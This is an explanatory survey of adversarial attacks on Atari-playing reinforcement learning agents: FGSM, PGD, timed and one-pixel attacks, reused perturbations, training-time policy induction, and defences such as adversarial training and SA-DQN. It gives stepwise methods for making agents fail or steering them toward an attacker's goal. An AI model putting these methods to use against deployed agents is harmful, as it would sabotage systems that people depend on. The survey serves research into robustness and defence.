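In 2017 three teams reported that adversarial perturbations, which change the agent's input but not the game itself, work against agents that play from the screen. The teams borrowed their methods from research on image classifiers. The most common method was FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

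### How small changes add up

FGSM is easiest to follow for a linear function, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the output and may move each input up or down by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, always by the full ε:

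change to input i = ε × sign(wᵢ)

Every input now pushes the output in the same direction, and the output rises by

ε × n × (average size of the weights)

This total grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays the same. With enough inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs. The output that matters to an attacker is the action gap, the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, because the agent changes its action when the gap falls below zero. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the gap changes by 0.01 on average for each unit of change in an input. With ε = 0.001, an attacker who chooses every sign correctly shifts the gap by

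0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 0.28

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 168:

0.001 × 0.01 × 168 ≈ 0.0017

The attacker's change typically has 168 times the effect of random noise of the same size. To match it, random noise would need to change every pixel by 0.168, about a sixth of the range from black to white. The ratio is this large only if all the inputs matter equally. If the network ignored nine tenths of them, the ratio would be about 53.

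A shift of 0.28 changes the agent's action only if it is larger than the gap between the Q-values. In DeepMind's Pong rally, the Q-values were almost equal while the ball was far away, so even a much smaller shift would change the choice. When the paddle had to move up immediately, "up" was worth about 1.6 more than "down". With the invented gradient, making the agent prefer "down" would take an ε of nearly 0.006.

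### From a linear function to a policy

A neural network is not linear, but FGSM treats it as if it were, close to the current input. It replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the rate at which some quantity changes as each input changes. Huang and colleagues applied this to a policy as follows:

1. Give the network the current input and note the action with the highest probability.
2. Assume that this action is the right one, and compute a loss that grows as its probability falls: loss = −log(probability of that action).
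3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss for each of the 28,224 inputs.
4. Move every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Let the agent choose its action from the altered input.

The attacker does not need to know the best move, because a well-trained agent's choice is a good estimate of it. The method pushes the agent away from that choice without looking for the most damaging alternative, so the agent may end up with an action that is just as good.

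DQN needs an extra step because it has no probabilities, and a slight change to a pixel either leaves its choice exactly as it was or reverses it. The gradient of the choice is therefore zero for almost every input, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function:

probability of action a = exp(Q(a)) / (sum of exp(Q(b)) over all actions b)

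With only two actions, the loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−action gap))

so raising the loss is the same as shrinking the gap. With more actions, every alternative contributes to the loss, and those with Q-values closest to the best contribute most. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent plays as usual.

The linear explanation shows why tiny changes can matter, but it does not accurately describe what happens inside a network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on image classifiers, which, like DQN, consist of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were exactly right, the original and altered images would lie on the same piece. The study found many pieces between them, and more in FGSM's direction than in random directions.

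FGSM can also work on agents with few inputs. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, it clearly lowered DQN's performance on a simulated moon landing with only eight input numbers. Eight small changes cannot add up the way 28,224 can, so DQN's choices there must be sensitive for some other reason.

### Spending the same budget on fewer pixels

FGSM usually limits the largest change to any one input, a measure called the ℓ∞ norm. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. To make the three attacks comparable, they set each limit to the norm of a change of ε to all d inputs.

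| Limit | What the attacker does | Shift in a linear function |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm at most ε | Moves every input by ε | ε × d × average gradient size |
| ℓ2 norm at most ε√d | Moves each input in proportion to its gradient | ε × d × root-mean-square gradient |
| ℓ1 norm at most ε × d | Moves the few most influential inputs as far as they will go | up to ε × d × largest gradient |

With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the ℓ1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white, or seven pixels in each of the four frames. According to the linear formulas, this attack should do the most damage because it concentrates the whole change on the inputs to which the network is most sensitive, but it is also the easiest for a person to notice.

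### What Huang and colleagues found

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Like A3C, TRPO learns a probability for each action, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. All the agents used the same network architecture, which had two convolutional layers and 256 fully connected units and was smaller than the one in the 2015 version of DQN.

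For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one agent qualified. Each reported score is an average over ten plays of the game.

FGSM lowered performance substantially for every game and algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. DQN was more susceptible than the other two algorithms, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Because there were so few agents for each combination of game and algorithm, the evidence that all three algorithms are vulnerable is much stronger than the evidence for how they rank.

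The ℓ1 attacks lowered scores the most for a given ε, as expected from the linear formulas. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person would see two balls and might also hesitate, so this failure is less informative about the network than one caused by an invisible change. The ℓ∞ result is more surprising because a person would play the altered screen exactly as before.

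These four games are still a standard test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a newer attack, uses all four along with Breakout and Q*bert.

### Changes smaller than a screen can show

Digital images commonly store each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of that step, so rounding the altered input to 8 bits would recover the original picture, as Huang and colleagues note. Their attack at this size works only on the more precise numbers that pass from the image-processing routine to the network.

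Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than its data can record. Yet the DQN agent changes its action in response to pixel changes too small for its training images to record, at least if the program stored those images in 8 bits.

It also limits the attack in practice, because someone who could alter only a real display could not show a change of 0.001. They could also alter each frame only once, whereas under the formula an attacker can change all four frames at every decision. If only the newest frame could change, the shift in the worked example would fall from 0.28 to about 0.07.

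Rounding is not a dependable defence, however, because an attacker could move a quarter of the inputs by a whole step instead of moving every input by a quarter of a step. In the linear example the shift is the same, and it would be larger if the attacker chose the most influential inputs. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses much coarser rounding as a defence, but ordinary 8-bit images do not offer that protection.

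Later experiments have used whole steps. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked ordinary DQN and A3C agents with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small gradient steps instead of FGSM's single large one and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. They attacked every frame and averaged the scores over 20 games.

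| Game | Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong | A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, changing each pixel by one brightness level took DQN from winning every point to losing every point. The A3C agents, which had not learned Freeway, were hardly affected by this attack but failed when the change was five brightness levels. The DQN agents came from an earlier study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), so the two sets of agents differed in more than their algorithm. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes that both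 studies used simpler versions of the games than the traditional Atari set-up, so the scores without an attack are not comparable with those in other work.

### Random noise and maps of the agent's choices

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that FGSM, which carefully chooses the sign of each pixel's change, succeeded with far smaller changes than random noise did. The paper tested both on an A3C agent that played Pong from a single 42×42 frame, or 1,764 numbers. Noise that added a random amount between 0 and 0.02 to each pixel did little harm, but noise of up to 0.05 severely damaged play. The FGSM tests used ε of 0.001 and 0.005.

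For an input of this size, the linear argument implies that choosing the sign of each pixel's change gives at most a 42-fold advantage over random noise. The sizes Kos and Song tested roughly fit this limit, since their 0.05 noise setting is 10 to 50 times as large as the two FGSM budgets. The comparison is inexact because their noise only brightened pixels. At the 0.05 setting, it raised pixel values by 0.025 on average, and an agent might respond to that overall brightening as well as to the random variation between pixels.

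They also mapped how the agent's choice changes around one frame. One axis of the map follows the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and the other follows a random direction at right angles to it. At each point, they added the corresponding mixture of the two changes to the frame, sampled seven actions from the policy and coloured the point by the most common one. The map showed many small patches instead of the large area of one colour that stable choices would produce around the original frame, so slightly different images led to different actions.

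Several of Pong's six joystick actions have the same effect, so some patches could have been harmless changes between equivalent actions. Kos and Song therefore redrew the map with only three outcomes (moving up, moving down and doing nothing), and it was still fragmented.

Part of this pattern may come from how the map was drawn. A3C chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, so seven draws do not always reveal the most likely one. If two actions had probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one would win a vote of seven about 39% of the time, and the map would look speckled even if the probabilities varied smoothly. Plotting the probabilities would have avoided this. The maps also cover only one frame, so they illustrate the idea but give little evidence of how common such fragmentation is.

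### Attacks without access to the network

All the attacks so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, so they train a substitute network, compute the perturbation for that, and hope it also works on the target.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of substitute. One used the same algorithm and settings as the target but started from different random weights. The other used a different algorithm. Attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less, and those from a different algorithm were the weakest. Even these significantly lowered scores in most games, especially with a larger ε. The ℓ1 attacks lost very little strength when the substitute used a different algorithm, perhaps because a false ball misleads any agent that has learned to follow the ball.

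Attacks can transfer between agents even though each agent gathers its own experience and may learn to play differently. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between classifiers because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that harms one often partly harms another. The two harmful directions need to overlap only slightly. In the worked example, if the substitute's signs matched the target's for 55% of the inputs, the attack would shift the gap by a tenth of the full amount, or 0.028, which is still about 17 times the effect of random signs.

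The test was easier for the attacker than a real black-box attack would be, because all the agents had the same network design and received identically processed images, even when their algorithms differed. An attacker who did not know how the target shrank its frames might do considerably worse.

### Interfering while the agent learns

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used a black-box attack to try to make a DQN agent learn to play as the attacker chose. They used their own version of Pong, in which an ordinary DQN won 51% of the time after about 16 hours of training.

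They first tested whether perturbations could change the agent's choice of action and whether they transferred to another network. At intervals during training, they took 100 situations from the agent's memory and tried to change its preferred action to a randomly chosen one. They compared FGSM with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which alters a small number of influential pixels. JSMA succeeded every time, while FGSM's success rate fell slowly as training went on. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second DQN with a similar design. The two networks had trained on the same stored experience, which makes transfer more likely than it was between Huang and colleagues' independently trained agents.

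The full attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker trains a separate DQN to lose at Pong by reversing the reward.
2. The attacker starts a copy of the target with random weights and trains it on the same observations that the target receives.
3. After each move, the losing agent picks an action for the next screen.
4. JSMA computes a perturbation that makes the copy prefer that action.
5. The target receives the perturbed screen and learns from it.

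The final step exploits how DQN learns. Its training target includes the highest Q-value in the next situation, so an altered image of that situation corrupts the value it learns for its current action. The attacker cannot change the score or the agent's weights. The attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there, and it kept losing throughout the experiment.

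The result shows that the interference works, but not that the agent had adopted the attacker's policy, because the perturbed screens could also have made it choose badly at the time, whatever it was learning. Testing it afterwards on clean screens would have separated the two effects. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), a follow-up study of DQN under training-time attacks, did include such tests. When the probability of perturbing each observation stayed below a threshold, the agents recovered during training and then played almost as well on clean screens as agents that were never attacked.

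### Why DQN may be more exposed than A3C

DQN did worse than A3C in the experiments of both Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues. Of the several possible reasons, the one with the most theory behind it is that DQN's action gaps are small. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) explain in *Increasing the Action Gap* why these gaps tend to be small in video games. Q-values assume good play after the current action, and each decision lasts only a fifteenth of a second. The agent can usually correct a wrong action at the next decision, so that action's Q-value is only slightly lower than the best. A small error in the network's estimates can then rank the wrong action first.

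Altering a single frame does little harm, because choosing an action with nearly the same value as the best one barely reduces the agent's return. But an attacker who alters every frame can cause the same mistake repeatedly, so the agent never makes the later correction on which its Q-values are based. In a simple two-state problem of Bellemare and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, always repeating a slightly wrong action reduces the return by about twice as much as taking it once. The loss could be much greater in Pong, because a paddle that drifts the wrong way for long enough misses the ball.

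There is indirect evidence that small gaps between action values make DQN's choices unstable. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often an agent's preferred action changes during training. In Double DQN, a single update to the weights changed it in about 9% of situations. They had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, and the median guess was 1,000. Most of the changes were between buttons with different effects. The changes became much less frequent with advantage learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions.

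Schaul and colleagues altered the weights and not the pixels, so their experiment supports the idea without testing it against an attack. A direct test would train DQN with and without advantage learning and attack both with the same ε. Wider gaps alone would not be enough. For a nearly linear network, the ε needed to change the action is roughly

ε needed = action gap / (number of inputs × average gradient size)

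Multiplying all the Q-values by ten would make the gap ten times wider and the gradient ten times steeper, so the attack would work exactly as before. To resist the attack better, an agent needs a wider gap relative to its gradient.

Another possible reason is that DQN switches to a different action when its top two Q-values swap places, whereas a small change to the input may alter A3C's action probabilities only slightly. This may have helped A3C in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it cannot explain Oikarinen and colleagues' results. Their A3C agents always took the most probable action during testing and still withstood the smallest attack.

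Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two other reasons for this. Their A3C network contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch and so discard many small changes. A3C also acts more randomly during training, which may teach it to recover from an occasional wrong move. They did not test either suggestion separately. Max-pooling cannot explain the difference that Huang and colleagues found, because all three algorithms in their study used the same network.

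A3C's advantage may also be smaller than the scores suggest. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated a more pessimistic score that does not depend on any particular attack. At each step, they bounded how far a perturbation within the budget could move the network's outputs, listed every action that could then have the highest output, and made the agent take the worst of them. At ε = 1/255, the ordinary A3C agent's score in Pong fell from 21 to −21, the same as DQN's. Such bounds can be very loose for a network that has not been trained to resist attacks, so the list may include actions that no real perturbation could cause. The agent's true performance against the best possible attack lies somewhere between the two scores.

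## Attacks on only a few frames or a few pixels

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame the agent received. In Pong, most of these perturbations are unnecessary, because the agent can usually recover from a wrong move unless the ball is about to arrive. An attacker who can identify the critical moments needs to alter far fewer frames, which also makes the attack harder to notice.

Finding those moments by trial and error is impractical because in a game with L decisions there are 2^L ways to choose which ones to attack, and every wrong action changes the screens that follow. Researchers have instead used the outputs of the agent's network to estimate when a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's score.

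### Waiting until the agent expects to score

Kos and Song computed their A3C Pong agent's estimate of future reward from each unaltered frame and added an FGSM perturbation only when the estimate exceeded 1.4. They reasoned that a high estimate means the agent is close to scoring. The attack perturbed about 120 frames per game and was very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame instead altered about 125 frames per game but did much less damage.

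A game with 125 perturbations, one every ten frames, would last roughly 1,250 frames, so the timed attack altered about a tenth of the frames. The size of the perturbations is uncertain because ε is 0.001 in the text but 0.005 in the figure captions. Only 0.005 is larger than one brightness level.

A high reward estimate is only a rough guide to when an action matters. For example, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score no matter what it does, so a perturbation has no effect on the point. Kos and Song also tested only one algorithm on one game.

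### Waiting until the choice of action matters

A more direct measure is how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined this preference for A3C as

c = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action)

For DQN, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. In DeepMind's Pong rally, "up" and "down" had nearly equal Q-values while the ball was far away, so c would be close to 0. When "up" was worth about 1.6 more than "down", a softmax over those two actions gives probabilities of 83% and 17%, so c is the difference between them, 0.66. The attacker perturbs the screen only when c reaches a threshold β, so a lower β means more frequent attacks.

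Lin and colleagues also replaced FGSM, which may leave the agent with an equally good action. They used a slower method from Carlini and Wagner's work on image classifiers to search for a small change that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. They stopped the search once no pixel changed by more than 0.007, less than two brightness levels. In one Pong game, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, changed "up" to "down" and the agent missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

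The team attacked DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The paper shows the scores only as curves. The 25% figure favours the attack, because the researchers tried several thresholds and took the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. A real attacker would have to find that threshold first.

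A wider action gap takes a larger perturbation to overturn, so the moments that matter most should also be the hardest to attack. The attack's success suggests that changes of 0.007 were often large enough even at those moments.

### Steering the agent to a chosen situation

Lin and colleagues' second tactic, the "enchanting attack", aims to bring the agent to a particular screen after a set number of steps:

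1. The attacker trains a network on recorded play to predict the screen that a sequence of actions will produce.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. After five rounds, the attacker takes the best sequence found.
3. The attacker perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence.
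4. The attacker plans again from the next screen, so that one failed perturbation does not ruin the whole attempt.

To choose targets without bias, the researchers saved the game, took random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and attacked. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the screen harder to predict.

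An attack counted as successful if the final screen was within a fixed pixel distance of the target. Much of an Atari screen stays the same from one moment to the next, so an agent that was not attacked might sometimes meet this test too. The paper does not report how often it would.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the attacker a goal that lasts the whole game. In Pong, the attacker earned a reward each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. They trained a second network on this reward to perturb the inputs to a trained DQN, whose weights stayed fixed. They report that the attacked agents increasingly pursued the attacker's goal. Unlike Behzadan and Munir's attack, which interfered with an agent while it was learning, this one redirects an agent that has finished training.

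### Changing one pixel

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) allowed the attacker to alter only a few pixels in only some frames, without access to the network's weights. The attacker could submit images to the agent and read the probability it gave to each action. For DQN, a softmax again converted the Q-values into probabilities.

To choose pixels, the researchers maximised

D = (highest probability among the other actions) − (probability of the original action)

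both measured on the altered image. If D is positive, another action has overtaken the original one, so an agent that always takes the most probable action will change its choice. The search began with ten random candidates, each specifying the position and new brightness of the pixels to change. It kept the best candidates, combined and randomly altered them, and repeated this until D became positive or it had tried 400 images.

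To choose frames, they calculated the agent's uncertainty:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over all actions) / log(number of actions)

Uncertainty is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the agent is nearly sure of one. The attacker alters only frames whose uncertainty is below a threshold, assuming that a confident agent is facing a choice that matters.

The researchers tested DQN, PPO2 (a version of PPO), A2C and ACKTR on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q*bert and Beam Rider. All four used the same network design, and each result is an average over 30 runs. In most games, changing four pixels or fewer per attacked frame was enough to defeat the agents almost completely.

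Breakout gave the most extreme results. Changing one pixel in the selected frames cut all four agents' scores by more than half. With a stricter choice of frames, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535 reduced DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. The player has five lives, so this is little more than one altered frame per life. PPO2's score also dropped sharply after 27 altered frames.

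These pixels could change by any amount, even from black to white, so the attack could be visible. Breakout's ball covers very few pixels in the shrunken image, and the network might respond to a single bright dot as if it were a ball. A person who noticed the dot would probably keep following the real ball.

DQN's ranking against the other algorithms depended on the game and the measure:

- In Q*bert, changing two pixels cut DQN's score from 10,000 to 0.
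- In Space Invaders, A2C scored higher than DQN without an attack, but its score fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels.
- In Pong and Seaquest, DQN's score stayed steadier than PPO2's as the uncertainty threshold rose, until the threshold was close to 1.

The steadiness in Pong and Seaquest is probably due more to the measure than to DQN. Qu and colleagues explain that the probabilities derived from Q-values lead to far fewer attacks at a given threshold. In the DeepMind Pong example, a softmax over "up" and "down" gives an uncertainty of 0.65 even when the paddle must move up immediately, so an attacker using a threshold of 0.6 would not attack that frame.

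Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most games, though not in Pong, and suggested that stronger agents might be more robust. The Space Invaders result is a counterexample, because the agent with the higher score lost performance faster.

### One perturbation for the whole game

An attacker may not need a new perturbation for each frame. Kos and Song computed one every tenth frame, reused it on the frames in between, and found this as effective as computing a new one for every frame. Qu and colleagues started some searches from the pixels that had worked on the previous attacked frame, and sometimes those pixels worked again without further search.

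*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that prepares a single perturbation before the game and uses it throughout. The attacker records one game and keeps the situations where the agent's preferences are stronger than average. Starting from no change, the attacker goes through these situations one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that does, keeping the change to every pixel within ε. The attacker stops when the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the recorded situations.

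The UAP-S version gives each of the four stacked frames its own pattern, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. The researchers tested DQN, PPO and A2C on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With ε of 0.004 (about one brightness level) or more, UAP-S cut every agent's score by more than half. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect. The table shows DQN's average scores over ten games with ε = 0.01.

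| Game | No attack | FGSM, recomputed for each input | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 | −19.8 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Reusing a perturbation weakens the attack only slightly in these two games, which suggests that the network is sensitive to similar pixel changes on many different screens. Atari games may make the attack easier because, as Tekgul and colleagues point out, one playthrough differs little from the next.

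CopyCAT, by Hussenot and colleagues, uses the same idea to control the agent. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the attacker prepares one perturbation for each action and adds the one that matches the action they want the agent to take. Reused perturbations also remain a standard comparison for newer attacks. For example, *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings, includes such a comparison.

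### What each attacker would need

All these attacks require the attacker to change the image before it reaches the network. They differ in what else the attacker must know and how much work the attacker must do during play.

| Attack | Access to the agent | Work during play |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on every input | Weights | One gradient per decision, plus changes to frames already in the agent's memory |
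| Timed by predicted reward (Kos and Song) | Weights | One reward estimate per frame, plus a gradient when attacking |
| Timed by preference (Lin and colleagues) | Weights | A slow search for each attacked frame |
| Enchanting (Lin and colleagues) | Weights, plus recorded play | 10,000 predicted action sequences per decision, plus a search for the perturbation |
| A few pixels (Qu and colleagues) | Action probabilities only | Up to 400 trial images per attacked frame |
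| Reused perturbation (Tekgul and colleagues) | Weights, plus one recorded game | Adding a stored pattern to each frame |

An attacker must compute each perturbation before the next frame. Tekgul and colleagues calculated that this leaves about 16 milliseconds in Pong. FGSM is fast enough, at 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, but it changes all four stacked frames, three of which the agent has already stored. The attacker would therefore have to rewrite the agent's memory, and anyone able to do that would have little need for a subtle perturbation.

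UAP-O avoids this problem. The attacker prepares one pattern before the game, which took 138 seconds for the DQN Pong agent, and adds it to each frame as the frame arrives, which took 0.027 milliseconds. UAP-O is the most practical attack in the table for someone who has a copy of the network. For someone without one, Qu and colleagues' attack is closer to a realistic threat, although few deployed systems would let a stranger submit 400 images between two frames and read the exact probabilities.

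### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attack can also be too strong to reveal a flaw in the network. If a perturbation hides the ball completely, nobody could play well. Attacks this strong also make it hard to train agents under attack as a defence, because an agent that cannot succeed receives no useful reward to learn from.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An attacker can remove nearly all of an agent's information in open ground, where the agent has time to recover, but doing the same on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route; otherwise, the attack has to be weaker there.

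Their solution is to limit the attack separately in each situation. An attack is reward-preserving at level α if

best return possible under the attack ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return)

The normal return is the best possible without an attack, and the worst-case return is the best possible against the strongest allowed attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, a player who has adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least 68. The agent's actual score can fall much lower if it has not adapted.

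In practice, nobody knows the best possible returns. Schott and colleagues train an extra network to predict the return for different perturbation sizes, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of a perfect player. A gradient sets the direction of the perturbation and the predictions guide its size, so the limit is only approximate.

In Pong, this rule would tend to weaken the attack as the ball reaches the paddle, which is when Lin and colleagues' attacker strikes. Lin and colleagues wanted to cause the most damage with the fewest perturbations, while Schott and colleagues wanted attacks that an agent could learn from.

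They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by perturbing its sensor readings. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size coped well with that size but poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Training against attacks of random sizes worked over a wider range, and training against reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.6 gave better scores still, with or without an attack at test time. Each setting had only three training runs. An Atari version would have to predict returns from the screen and recognise the few moments when a small perturbation can cost the agent a life.

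## Training agents to withstand perturbations

An obvious defence is to train the agent on perturbed frames. After their A3C agent had learned ordinary Pong, Kos and Song continued its training while altering every frame with either random noise or an FGSM perturbation. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM.

The retrained agents withstood attacks both larger and smaller than those used in retraining. For example, an agent retrained at ε = 0.001 withstood attacks at 0.005, and one retrained at 0.005 withstood attacks at 0.001 and 0.01. Retraining on strong enough random noise also helped. These results cover one algorithm and one game, and Kos and Song called them preliminary.

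Kos and Song also redrew their map of the agent's choices around a single frame, and the retrained agents' maps looked even more fragmented than the original agent's. The retrained agents were harder to attack, but their choices near that frame were no steadier. This may be because the attack was weak. An agent can learn to resist FGSM's single step while a longer search, such as PGD, still finds a small change that harms its play. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks might still succeed.

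A later test supports the warning. For *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues trained DQN agents with half of the frames under attack, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The training made the agents worse at the ordinary game and gave them almost no protection. In Pong, where ordinary DQN scored 21 without an attack, the agent trained this way scored 10.1 without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, with one. In Road Runner, it scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one.

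### A decision process with an adversary

Huan Zhang and colleagues argued that methods borrowed from image classification need a proper theory before they can work in reinforcement learning. They began with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a game. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. They added an adversary, written ν, that changes what the agent sees:

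1. The game is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s), a set of states close to s.
3. The agent chooses its action by looking at ν(s).
4. The game continues from s, which the adversary has not changed.

In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the real one by more than ε.

For an agent whose policy is fixed, the strongest adversary always exists, and its effect follows from an equation much like the one behind DQN's targets:

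value under attack in s = lowest value, over all ŝ in B(s), of the average of (reward + γ × value under attack in the next state)

Here ŝ is a picture the adversary could show, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the actions the agent might take on seeing ŝ. The adversary is in effect playing its own game, in which its moves are pictures and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

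Finding the best agent is harder, because the strongest adversary changes whenever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues showed that a best agent may not exist, using a small game with three states and two actions, A and B. The agent earns one point for choosing B in state 1, or A in state 2 or 3. The adversary may disguise any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, earning a point at every decision gives a discounted total of 100.

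| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action in every state, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right action in every state, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always B, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The agent that plays best without an adversary earns nothing against one, because the adversary always shows it a state that calls for the wrong action. The agent that chooses its actions by coin flip ignores the screen, so the adversary cannot affect it.

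An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, and no policy in this game does. To match "always A" from states 2 and 3, a policy has to choose A there every time. If it ever chose B on seeing state 1, the adversary would show it state 1 while the game was in state 2 or 3. The policy must therefore always choose A, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where a coin flip between A and B earns 50.

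The example requires an adversary that can disguise a state completely, which a change of one brightness level cannot normally do to an Atari screen. It also requires judging a policy from every state at once, whereas someone who only cares about the score from a game's opening screen could still rank all the policies. The proof covers agents that respond only to the current picture, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could consider agents that also use earlier pictures.

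### How much an attack can cost

Even without an optimal policy, Zhang and colleagues could limit the damage to a given one:

largest loss of value in any state ≤ α × (largest change in the agent's action probabilities)

The change is the total variation distance between the action probabilities for the real state and those for a permitted disguise. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the agent would never choose the same action in both cases. The constant is

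α = 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest possible reward)

For Atari this limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, as in the team's training, α is 19,802. The discounted total always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The limit is therefore informative only when the change in probabilities is below about 1%. DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the change is either 0 or 1, and the limit is useful only if no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action in any state.

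Real games are less extreme than this, and the result is more useful as a reason for a training method. An attacker gains nothing if the agent chooses the same action for every picture in B(s).

### The hinge term in SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues turned this into SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN) by adding a penalty to DQN's usual training:

quantity to reduce = error in the Q-values + κ × penalty

penalty = sum over s of max { largest value of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

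The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is one of the situations drawn from the agent's memory for the current update.
- a\* is the action that the network prefers on seeing the unaltered s.
- ŝ is any picture in B(s), and a is any action other than a\*. The "largest value" is taken over all such pictures and actions.
- c is a small positive number, the lead that a\* should keep over its rivals.
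- κ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

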